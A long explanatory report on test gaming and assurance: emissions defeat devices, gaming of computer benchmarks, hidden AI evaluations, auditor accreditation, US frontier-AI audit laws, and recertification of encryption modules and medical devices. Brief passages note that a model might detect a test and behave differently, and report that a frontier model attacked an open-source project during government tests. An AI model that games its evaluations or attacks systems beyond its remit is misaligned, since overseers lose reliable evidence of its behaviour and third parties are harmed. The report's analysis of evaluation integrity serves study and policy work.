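Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. One car exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, yet both met it in the laboratory. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, but the road tests started with warm engines, so cold starts could not explain the excess.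 The third car met the standard on every route except the hilly one.

Three cars are a small sample, and Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about those three. But a fifteenfold excess is far too large to be measurement error, and it justified an investigation. The report did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. After regulators demanded an explanation, the company admitted in September 2015 that its cars had a second calibration for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. It later agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and another $1.5 billion in civil cases.

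### On-road testing and the conformity factor

The EU had been working on better tests since before the scandal. In September 2017 it began to replace the NEDC with a more realistic laboratory cycle, the WLTP, and added an on-road test called Real Driving Emissions (RDE). In the RDE test, someone drives a car fitted with portable instruments in real traffic, within limits on factors such as temperature, altitude and driving style. The manufacturer cannot know in advance exactly how fast the car will be going at each second.

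Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so EU law multiplies the laboratory limit by a conformity factor to set the highest result allowed on the road. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the rules, traces the factor through several revisions. The table applies the factor to the 80 mg/km limit for diesel cars.

| Stage | Factor | Highest result allowed | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 2.1 | 168 mg/km | September 2017 |
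| Euro 6d, as first adopted | 1.5 | 120 mg/km | Planned for January 2020; replaced before it applied |
| Euro 6d, as revised in 2018 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km | January 2020 |
| Euro 6e | 1.10 | 88 mg/km | September 2023 |

The factor had two justifications. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) set the first value, 2.1, to give manufacturers time to adapt, and the later value to cover only the extra uncertainty of portable instruments. A car that emitted 160 mg/km, twice the limit, could pass in the first period even if the instruments were accurate. Combining the two purposes in one number made the instruments look less accurate than they were. A temporary limit with a separately stated measurement tolerance would have been clearer.

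The tolerance protects manufacturers from measurement error, much as the margin police allow in speed checks protects drivers. It became less necessary as instruments improved. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, assessed the uncertainty each year, and its results supported a factor of 1.32 in 2020 and 1.23 in 2021, but the legal factor stayed at 1.43 until Euro 6e.

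Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor in court. According to EUbusiness, they argued that the Commission had no right to set values looser than the Euro 6 limit. In December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission lacked the power to do this on its own, and annulled part of the regulation. The court did not decide whether the tolerance was technically necessary.

The Commission then asked the EU's legislators to restore the factor. The European Parliament wanted to abolish it by 30 September 2022, while the Council, which represents the member states, thought portable measurements were still too inaccurate. They had not agreed by April 2021. In January 2022 the higher court set aside the 2018 judgment because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court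 of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022). The factor survived on procedural grounds after more than three years of doubt about its legality. A standards body that expects to revise a tolerance can avoid some of this trouble by deciding at the start who may change it and on what evidence.

### Speed benchmarks for computers

Computer makers have a similar incentive, since a higher benchmark score helps sell machines. They have mostly policed themselves through industry bodies. One of the oldest is the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), founded in 1988. Its CPU 2017 benchmark measures how fast a computer runs a set of programs taken from real applications, and users get the programs' source code.

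A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, and a better compiler makes the same program run faster. SPEC's run rules therefore govern compilers as well as machines. For a "base" score, the tester must use the same compiler settings for all programs in the same language. For an optional "peak" score, the tester may tune each program separately. Any optimisation must also benefit a wider class of programs than the benchmark. The tester must disclose the hardware, software and settings in enough detail for others to repeat the run, and a SPEC committee reviews results before SPEC publishes them.

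These rules have not removed the temptation to build products for the test. SPEC's 1989 suite included a program that multiplied matrices and spent nearly all its time on a single line of code. Compiler writers reorganised that calculation, which raised the program's score several times over. The technique was legitimate and useful elsewhere, but the score was no longer a good measure of the machine's speed, so SPEC dropped the program from the 1992 suite.

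In February 2024 SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results from its CPU 2017 benchmark suite as non-compliant. The testers had used versions of an Intel compiler with an optimisation aimed at the suite's program for converting XML documents into other formats. SPEC ruled that the optimisation relied on advance knowledge of the benchmark's code and data and had little use outside it. The overall score is a geometric mean, so making one of ten programs 50% faster raises it by about 4%, which could be enough to overtake a rival's product.

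Server makers had submitted many of these results, and one that used a commercially available compiler might not have known what was inside it. As with Bosch and Volkswagen, the firm named on the result had not written the relevant code.

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), also founded in 1988, has stricter checks. Its benchmarks measure how many business transactions, such as orders, a database system can process, and how much the system costs relative to that performance. In 1993 a consultancy accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database mainly to raise its score on a TPC benchmark. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, which did not mention such features. The TPC then banned such "benchmark specials", and Oracle withdrew its results on that benchmark.

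To apply the ban, an auditor can investigate whether the vendor documents and supports a feature, whether customers use it or the vendor discourages them from doing so, and whether it exploits something peculiar to the benchmark. For the TPC's main benchmarks, an independent, TPC-certified auditor must check the result before publication, and the vendor must publish a full disclosure report. This process is expensive, so it suits a small number of commercially important results better than thousands of routine ones.

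MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, applies similar ideas to measuring the speed of computers for AI, rather than the ability of the models. Its training benchmark, for example, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. Everyone in the "closed" division has to use an equivalent model and largely the same method, so the results compare the hardware and software fairly. The "open" division allows other models and methods, which leaves room for new ideas but makes the scores harder to compare.

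Participants in MLPerf submit their results by a common deadline, then examine one another's code and logs before publication. As rivals, they have the expertise and motive to find faults, but they may also share an interest in not reporting a shortcut they all use. An outsider cannot easily tell how many problems the review catches. MLPerf's rules forbid systems from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently in response, and its inference benchmark has included checks for systems that store answers to repeated requests instead of recalculating them.

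### Which remedies worked

In both the emissions and computer cases, manufacturers knew the test in advance and gained from a good result, and for years nobody independent systematically measured the products in ordinary use. There is some evidence that the gain mattered. The gap between tested and real-world CO2 emissions stopped growing after 2015, when manufacturers had already met one target and the next was years away. But Tietge and colleagues also mention other possible reasons, including fewer new models, greater scrutiny and manufacturers running out of loopholes.

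Varying the test conditions has the best record. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports road tests of 117 cars. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the on-road rules met their NOx limits, including the conformity factor. Most of the older diesels exceeded theirs, some by a factor of ten or more. The centre used the same method for both groups, so differences in testing do not explain the result. However, it tested within the conditions set by the regulation, and a car could still pollute more outside them.

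Even when a test varies its conditions, engineers can write software around the limits of those conditions. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes a study that found engines reducing their emission controls at outdoor temperatures around 12°C, or after a certain time or distance. Testers can find such thresholds only by changing the temperature and the length of the test.

A new fixed test, the WLTP, did less well. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that combustion-engine cars new in 2021 emitted 18% more CO2 on the road than under the WLTP, and those new in 2023 emitted 19% more. This gap is about half the old one, but it is growing again. For plug-in hybrids, real emissions in 2023 were about five times the official value, mainly because the official value is based on drivers using the battery far more than they do.

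The contrast between NOx and CO2 suggests that varied tests are harder to beat than fixed ones. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the on-road test has a legal limit for NOx but none for CO2, so manufacturers were under more pressure to reduce NOx.

The CO2 figures came from checks made after cars were sold. New cars in the EU have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and Díaz and colleagues used data from about 8 million cars. These data are much better evidence than drivers' own records, but they covered only 13% of the combustion cars new in 2023 because garages and inspectors collect much of the data later. Manufacturers' targets still depend on the official values, so the meters do not close the gap they reveal. The Commission must assess whether to adjust manufacturers' results for the gap from 2030. The European Commission explains that national authorities must also test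 cars already in use to verify their official values.

The equivalent for AI would be to measure a model's performance on real requests after release. The same kind of instrument can measure a car's NOx emissions in a laboratory and on a motorway, but no instrument can measure whether a chatbot gave a customer correct advice. Somebody has to read a sample of real conversations and judge them, which is slow, raises privacy questions and brings back all the problems of grading.

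Full disclosure helps more to correct results than to prevent abuse. Every SPEC report lists the compiler and its version, so once SPEC had found the fault, it could identify the affected results. But the reports did not show what the compiler did internally, and by then the faulty results had been public for some time.

Publishing a test's contents also creates a problem for AI tests that speed tests do not have. SPEC can distribute its programs with the expected output because the computer still has to run them, and the score depends on how long that takes. A language model trained on the test questions, a problem known as contamination, can recall the answers instead of working them out. At least some of the questions in an AI test must therefore stay hidden, even if the prompts, settings and scoring rules are public.

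### NIST's hidden tests

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026, is an attempt to test AI models on private data as a public service. A data provider, such as a research laboratory, supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else has access to. A model provider submits a model, and NIST runs the test and publishes the scores. The model's developer learns the results without being shown the questions. Participation is voluntary. NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

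The programme began with three tests and one model's results, so it had no record yet of how well its hidden data would remain reliable. All three tests involve interpreting images, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, and come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST scheduled the evaluation period to start in August. It plans four phases, beginning with very few additional tests and models while it works out its procedures, and eventually hopes to have hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields.

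Hidden data address contamination directly, and they would have stopped a compiler writer from tailoring an optimisation to one program. They do not prevent every kind of tuning. A developer that enters many versions of a model and advertises the one that scores best will benefit from luck, as did the laboratory that tried 20 prompts on the same questions. It could also use the scores to learn which changes help on the hidden items. NIST can limit this by restricting how often a developer may enter and by replacing the data periodically. A company that supplies a dataset should not have its own model ranked on it.

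Secrecy also does not prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested, since Volkswagen's software needed only signs that a test was in progress. This may matter little for image tasks like the first three, because it would be odd to build a model that deliberately performs worse outside tests. It would matter much more in a test of whether a model behaves safely.

NIST's *FAQs* also warn that a result is not an endorsement and that, with so few datasets, nobody should expect similar performance on new data and tasks. To find out how well a model reads its scans, a hospital would still have to test the model on them, or supply a dataset to NIST and wait for a place in the programme.

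## Who may test and certify an AI system, and what does a certificate show?

A hospital that cannot test a model itself has to rely on someone else's result, so it needs reason to believe the tester was competent and had nothing to gain from the outcome. In older industries, a chain of organisations provides that reason, each checking the next. Parts of this chain now exist for AI.

### The chain of trust

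Suppose a builder buys steel bars that come with a laboratory's test report. The builder has never visited the laboratory, but an accreditation body has. Its assessors watch the staff pull a bar apart, check when the machine was last calibrated, and review how the staff calculate measurement uncertainty. They assess the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. If the laboratory meets the standard, the accreditation body recognises it as competent to perform a list of named tests, known as its scope. Accreditation for tensile tests alone doesn't show that a laboratory can test fire doors.

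Laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. ISO/IEC 17043 sets the requirements for the organiser, who must, for example, check that the samples are alike. The usual measure is the z-score, which is the laboratory's result minus the reference value, divided by a standard deviation that the organiser sets. Suppose 20 laboratories give the same frozen model the 500 science questions, the reference value is 80% and the standard deviation is 2.2 points. A laboratory that reports 83% has a z-score of 3/2.2, or 1.4, which is acceptable because it is below 2. One that reports 87% has a z-score of 3.2. By convention, a laboratory with a z-score above 3 has to look for the cause.

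A certifier then decides whether the product meets a requirement. ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products, and bars the people who evaluated a product from deciding whether to certify it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of management systems, whose auditors read an organisation's policies, interview its staff and compare a sample of its records with what the policies require. Accreditation bodies, which follow ISO/IEC 17011, assess both kinds of certifier. They also evaluate their counterparts in other countries, so that a buyer in Japan has grounds to accept a report from Germany.

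| Link | Standard | State for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 | Exist in most large economies and can add AI to their work |
| Testing laboratories | ISO/IEC 17025 | Accreditation for narrow tests, such as whether a mask or photograph fools a face-recognition system; no agreed method for language models |
| Proficiency tests | ISO/IEC 17043 | No established scheme for language models; the government institutes' joint exercises come closest |
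| Product certifiers | ISO/IEC 17065 | General rules exist, but AI has few pass marks to certify against |
| Certifiers of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | In place: accredited certifiers audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 |

Management systems are ahead because an auditor can check a company's procedures before anyone has agreed how to test its model.

### What each kind of certificate shows

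ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, make particular people responsible for them, and correct its procedures when they fail. The organisation must also define how it will verify and validate its systems, but it chooses the criteria. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the certifiers, such as what their auditors must know about AI.

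Suppose the developer of model A has a release policy that requires a written risk assessment, a score of at least 75% on the 500-item science test and a manager's signature. An auditor asks for the records of several releases. They show that staff ran the test, recorded 78% for model A and obtained the signature, so the developer gets its 42001 certificate. A buyer that requires 80% then tests the same model, also gets 78%, and rejects it. Neither the auditor nor the buyer has made a mistake. The auditor might even have accepted a release that scored below 75%, if the policy let a manager approve exceptions and the manager had documented the reasons.

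Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its procedures, and its Mythos 5 model later attacked an open-source project during AISI's tests.

A certificate of tested behaviour would have to specify the dated version of the model, the test protocol, the requirement and the rule for handling uncertainty. It would show that this version met the requirement under the test conditions, but not whether the developer investigates complaints or tests the next version before releasing it. A management certificate is useful for those questions. How long either certificate stays valid after an update is a separate problem.

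### Self-assessment and third-party assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. For example, the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the law, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. This is a supplier's declaration, though the provider can be fined if it is false.

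Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, have stricter rules. The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can run its own tests if the provider's are not convincing. The lack of harmonised standards therefore affects who assesses the system as well as what they assess it against.

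AI in a product that already has its own safety law is assessed under that law. A medical device that needed a notified body before the AI Act still needs one, and the same assessment now also covers the Act's requirements.

General-purpose models get no certificate. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. Exceptions include cases where the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or where the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The duty therefore depends partly on how many evaluators there are.

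### Who tests frontier models now

Developers do most of the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. They have the best access, including to the weights, the training data and versions without safeguards, and they can test for months. They also have the most to lose from a bad result.

Some developers invite outside evaluators. METR and Apollo Research, two research organisations, have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The developer usually decides which versions the evaluators see, for how long, and what they may publish. An evaluator with five clients that pay equal fees could lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them. An unpaid evaluator avoids that risk but still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

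The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. This overstates the problem, because government institutes test some models too. The UK's AISI, for example, has published findings that embarrassed developers. Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees, and some of their staff can work with classified information about weapons. But developers mostly give them access voluntarily, so a developer that disliked a finding could withhold its next model. Governments also have their own interests, because they buy AI and promote their national industries.

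Anthropic published a proposal in June 2026 for what an evaluator should receive. According to *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's main conclusions, and would be free to publish its concerns as long as it protected confidential information. This list is fairly generous, given that Anthropic would itself be under review. In the committee's account, however, it does not include versions of the models without safeguards, which evaluators need to find out what a model could do for a malicious user.

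### American laws and proposals

The United States has no federal law on who may assess frontier models. The table compares the main state laws, bills and proposals as of early December 2026. Several use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for an assessor that a government has licensed or designated.

| Measure | Who assesses | What they assess | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor hired by the developer | Compliance with the law | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
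| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Designated IVOs and registered auditors | Risks and internal controls | Enacted; audits voluntary |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | Independent evaluators | Models' catastrophic risks | In negotiation until 5 January 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models, before internal or public use | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Models, before release | Bill |
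| FRONTIER Act | IVOs | Advanced models | Revised bill |
| Clearinghouse | Accredited firms that a neutral body assigns | Models and their developers | Proposal |
| June executive order | National security agencies | Models' cyber capabilities | In force; voluntary for developers |
| September accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Internal safety controls | Nonbinding; auditors due by 31 December |

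Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes the terms. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million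 for later ones.

The Illinois auditor mainly judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its requirements to publish and follow a safety framework. The result is closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than to a test report, because an auditor could find full compliance without running the model.

California has had more difficulty. As of July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several bills that had lost their audit requirements during the legislative process, and none that had become law with one. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write safety standards for AI. The bill's author removed the commission and its standards in August. The Senate then approved the bill with no votes against, though seven senators had opposed it in January (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). Governor Newsom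 signed it together with AB 1405 on 9 September (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Nobody has to hire an IVO, but a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence if someone later sues over harm. AB 1405 adds a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law. Registration is weaker than accreditation because applicants mostly have to supply information, pay a fee and accept rules of conduct. In an earlier version, available in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), one of those rules barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after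 the audit, but the final version bars them only during the audit.

The states' timelines are poorly aligned. Illinois requires audits starting the day California's criteria are due, a year before the California register has to open. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors, and legislation is possible in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

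Massachusetts could become the first state to require tests of the models themselves. Its Senate voted in July to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill has no such provision. The bill lapses unless the two chambers agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

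The bills in Congress differ mainly over whether the government should test models itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs). Government evaluators would not need to please a client, but the government would have to recruit enough of them, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have had federally licensed IVOs check each large developer twice a year. Eleven AI bills got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI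 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse so that developers no longer choose their own assessors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. A firm could then write a harsh report without fear of losing the client, because the client would not choose the next auditor. The Illinois and California payment rules stop a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The proposal's weakness is that the fees are opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out unless a law or its customers made it take part.

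### The White House framework

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models, starting with their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The text of the testing framework was still undisclosed in August. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the benchmarks are classified. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term with no public definition. The government may then ask for up to 30 days' access to it before the developer gives it to selected "trusted partners". There were no public criteria for choosing those partners.

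There are good reasons to keep cyberattack tests secret, but they do not explain why the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. This is another weakness of the arrangement. In the chain for steel, different organisations do these jobs so that one can catch the other's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They have secure facilities and take no money from developers, but they work for the same agencies that write the benchmarks, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

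By 30 September the president had signed a separate accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies and the White House task force agreed on deadlines, 凤凰网科技 reported. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire external auditors by 31 December, then write its internal control standards and set up an independent committee by the end of January. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably audit against. No one had fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls are meant to monitor.

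Calling the accord voluntary may understate the pressure on developers. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before any release of an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But a company that broke the accord would face no legal penalty under it, and the public does not have the text of the tests to help it judge a claim that a model passed. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and other organisations in asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits.

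### Should governments accredit evaluators now?

Currently, almost anyone can offer AI audits, and customers have little way to tell good auditors from bad ones. Good auditors are also scarce, and the shortage will soon matter. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet the Illinois requirements at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. With an accreditation scheme, both groups would know what they had to learn before 2028.

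Business groups have supplied an argument for accreditation while opposing audit laws. In a letter against an early version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it had no standards for auditors' methods or conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the field lacked a framework for deciding who may audit and how. If auditors won't invest in qualifications until audits are required, legislators who wait for qualified auditors before requiring audits will wait indefinitely. Anthropic suggested a way around this problem in 2024, when it argued that building a trial testing regime would teach people what an effective one looks like.

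The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argues in its letter against SB 813 that it is too early for a state to designate auditors. It says that methods still vary with the type of system and the risk, so designating auditors now may favour some methods before anyone knows whether they are the right ones. This objection is serious because accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is for particular tests, and there is no agreed test for most of what people want to know about a frontier model. The Center for Democracy and Technology sees real benefits in outside assessment, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also says that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

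But ISO/IEC 17025 also allows a laboratory to use its own methods, provided it validates them. Even without an agreed test, an accreditation body could check much of a laboratory's work, including whether it keeps its logs, calculates uncertainty correctly, protects secret questions and reads transcripts. Still, two accredited laboratories with different in-house methods could reach different conclusions about the same model. Accreditation could sensibly begin with published benchmarks run under a fixed protocol, where a proficiency test is possible. Tests of whether a model would evade human control could wait until laboratories can show that they get similar results.

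In the same letter, the alliance complains that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for IVOs and does not require them to hold recognised accreditation or have their methods independently validated. These are reasons for a stricter scheme, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that any scheme is premature. The alliance would build on international accreditation instead of a separate Californian system. This would spare companies some duplicate work. It also recommends risk management programmes and impact assessments, but companies would carry these out themselves, so developers would still be judging their own products.

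Accreditation could also keep useful people out. A large accounting firm can handle assessment visits and paperwork more easily than five researchers who have found a new way to make models misbehave. California has already exempted licensed accountants from some of its rules for registered auditors. The clearinghouse's fees could help new firms pay for accreditation. Legislators can also limit the requirement to formal audits. AB 1405 covers only audits of compliance with state law, so a researcher who tests a chatbot and publishes the results would not need to register.

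A certificate could also make people trust a system more than they should. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Under SB 813, for example, a company could commission a narrow audit and later produce it in court. The law states that such an audit is not conclusive and that the state endorses no model, but few customers will see a disclaimer on an agency's website.

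Having a reputation to lose does not always stop an auditor from approving false accounts. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the fraud at Enron came out, as evidence that auditors put their reputation at stake. But Andersen was licensed and had a strong reputation when it approved Enron's books. Congress responded to the scandal in 2002 by creating a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and reviews a selection of their past audits. An accreditation body for AI could similarly ask an evaluator for the saved replies from a few of its tests, chosen without notice, and score them again.

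## What happens to a certificate when the product changes?

Suppose a laboratory certifies in March that model A meets the 80% mark on the science test. In April the developer rewrites the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of every conversation. In May it moves the model to different chips, and in June it replaces the weights. A customer who signs up in July gets a service the laboratory never tested, but the March certificate is still on the developer's website. Regulators have faced this problem with encryption software and with medical devices that use machine learning, and they have handled the two in nearly opposite ways.

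### Encryption modules and the exact version

A cryptographic module is the software or hardware in a product that encrypts data. US federal agencies that protect sensitive data with encryption must use modules that the government has validated against a standard called FIPS 140. In the process NIST describes, the vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module against a list of requirements. The laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the United States and Canada run together. The programme's reviewers send back comments until they are satisfied, and then assign a certificate number.

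A certificate applies to an exact version of a product. In NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the firewall maker Check Point has separate entries for two releases of the same operating system, R82.10 and R82.20, even though both run on the same hardware. A full certificate lasts five years, but it can lose much of its value sooner even if the product never changes. NIST scheduled all remaining certificates under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to become "historical" after 21 September 2026. Agencies may keep modules with historical certificates in existing systems but may not put them in new ones.

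This precision lets a buyer check exactly what the laboratory tested, but it causes a problem when someone finds a flaw. Even if the vendor fixes the flaw within a week, an agency must either keep the validated version, which has a known flaw, or install the fix and run code that nobody has validated. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats unvalidated encryption as no protection at all, equivalent to plain text. That rule is sensible for home-made encryption, but a module with one corrected line still encrypts data.

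NIST offers a shorter route for changes that do not affect security (*FIPS 140-3 Management Manual*, 2025) and another for fixes to publicly listed vulnerabilities. The programme still has to approve the new version, so there is a delay between the fix and its certification.

The gap has often been long. Validation used to take six to twelve months, according to eSecurity Planet's *The U.S. Is Falling Behind on Encryption Standards*. The programme began accepting modules for review under FIPS 140-3 in 2022. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, written after the programme announced a remedy in February 2024, counts only 19 modules that had completed validation by then and calls the review a multi-year process. Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the programme had about 15 people.

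The list has since shrunk from 295 entries on 28 June 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 182 on 24 November. Of the 174 modules that NIST named in November, only 12 were waiting for a review to start, and about 50 were back with their laboratories, which had to answer reviewers' comments. Much of the remaining delay therefore comes after the review starts. For example, SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May (Archer, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, 2026), and the module was still going through comments six months later. Those six months do not include the time the laboratory had already spent on tests.

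### Attempts to shorten the wait

In 2024 the programme offered interim validation for modules that had been in the queue since before January. Vendors could accept a lighter review and a certificate valid for two years instead of five. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by another testing laboratory, atsec, described the queue as much improved when the offer closed that December, but Lawlor concluded a year later that the measure had not significantly shortened waiting times. Any time it saved came from giving up some of the scrutiny that a certificate is supposed to represent.

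The programme then planned quicker, focused reviews for some modules, such as the simplest software, and aimed to have no queue by mid-2026. The 12 modules in November suggest that it came fairly close, a few months late. The lists alone don't show how much of this was due to the focused reviews.

NIST, the laboratories and vendors are also trying to automate the work. They had a demonstration server running in 2025, and according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*, NIST has since published a final report on the project and a draft of another. Encryption is easy to test automatically because an algorithm has one right output for each input and key. Software could rerun a multiple-choice test of a language model just as easily, but a red-teaming exercise would be harder to rerun.

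Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, handles product changes through a process called assurance continuity. The developer lists every change since the certified version and analyses its effect on security. If the certifier agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a new evaluation. After a major change, a laboratory evaluates the product again but can reuse earlier evidence on unchanged parts. Extending a certificate does not include a new search for vulnerabilities, so the product may be open to attacks that were unknown at the time of the original evaluation.

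For assurance continuity to work, engineers must be able to trace which functions a change affects. They can usually do this for a change in ordinary code, but not for a change in a language model's weights.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally required a new submission when a manufacturer makes a significant change to an authorised medical device. This requirement works better for hip implants than for software that its maker wants to retrain every year. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

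The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency updated in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, which covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures
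- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised a manufacturer's plan for changing a product, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission. The FDA's guidance on these plans is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose a different approach that satisfies the law.

Fibresolve is one device that has been through such a change. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update from version 1, which used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1.

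The plan set the pass marks in advance. Version 2 had to meet the original minimums, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with IPF that the software identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without IPF that it correctly rules out. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior", meaning the developers could be confident it was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

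| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
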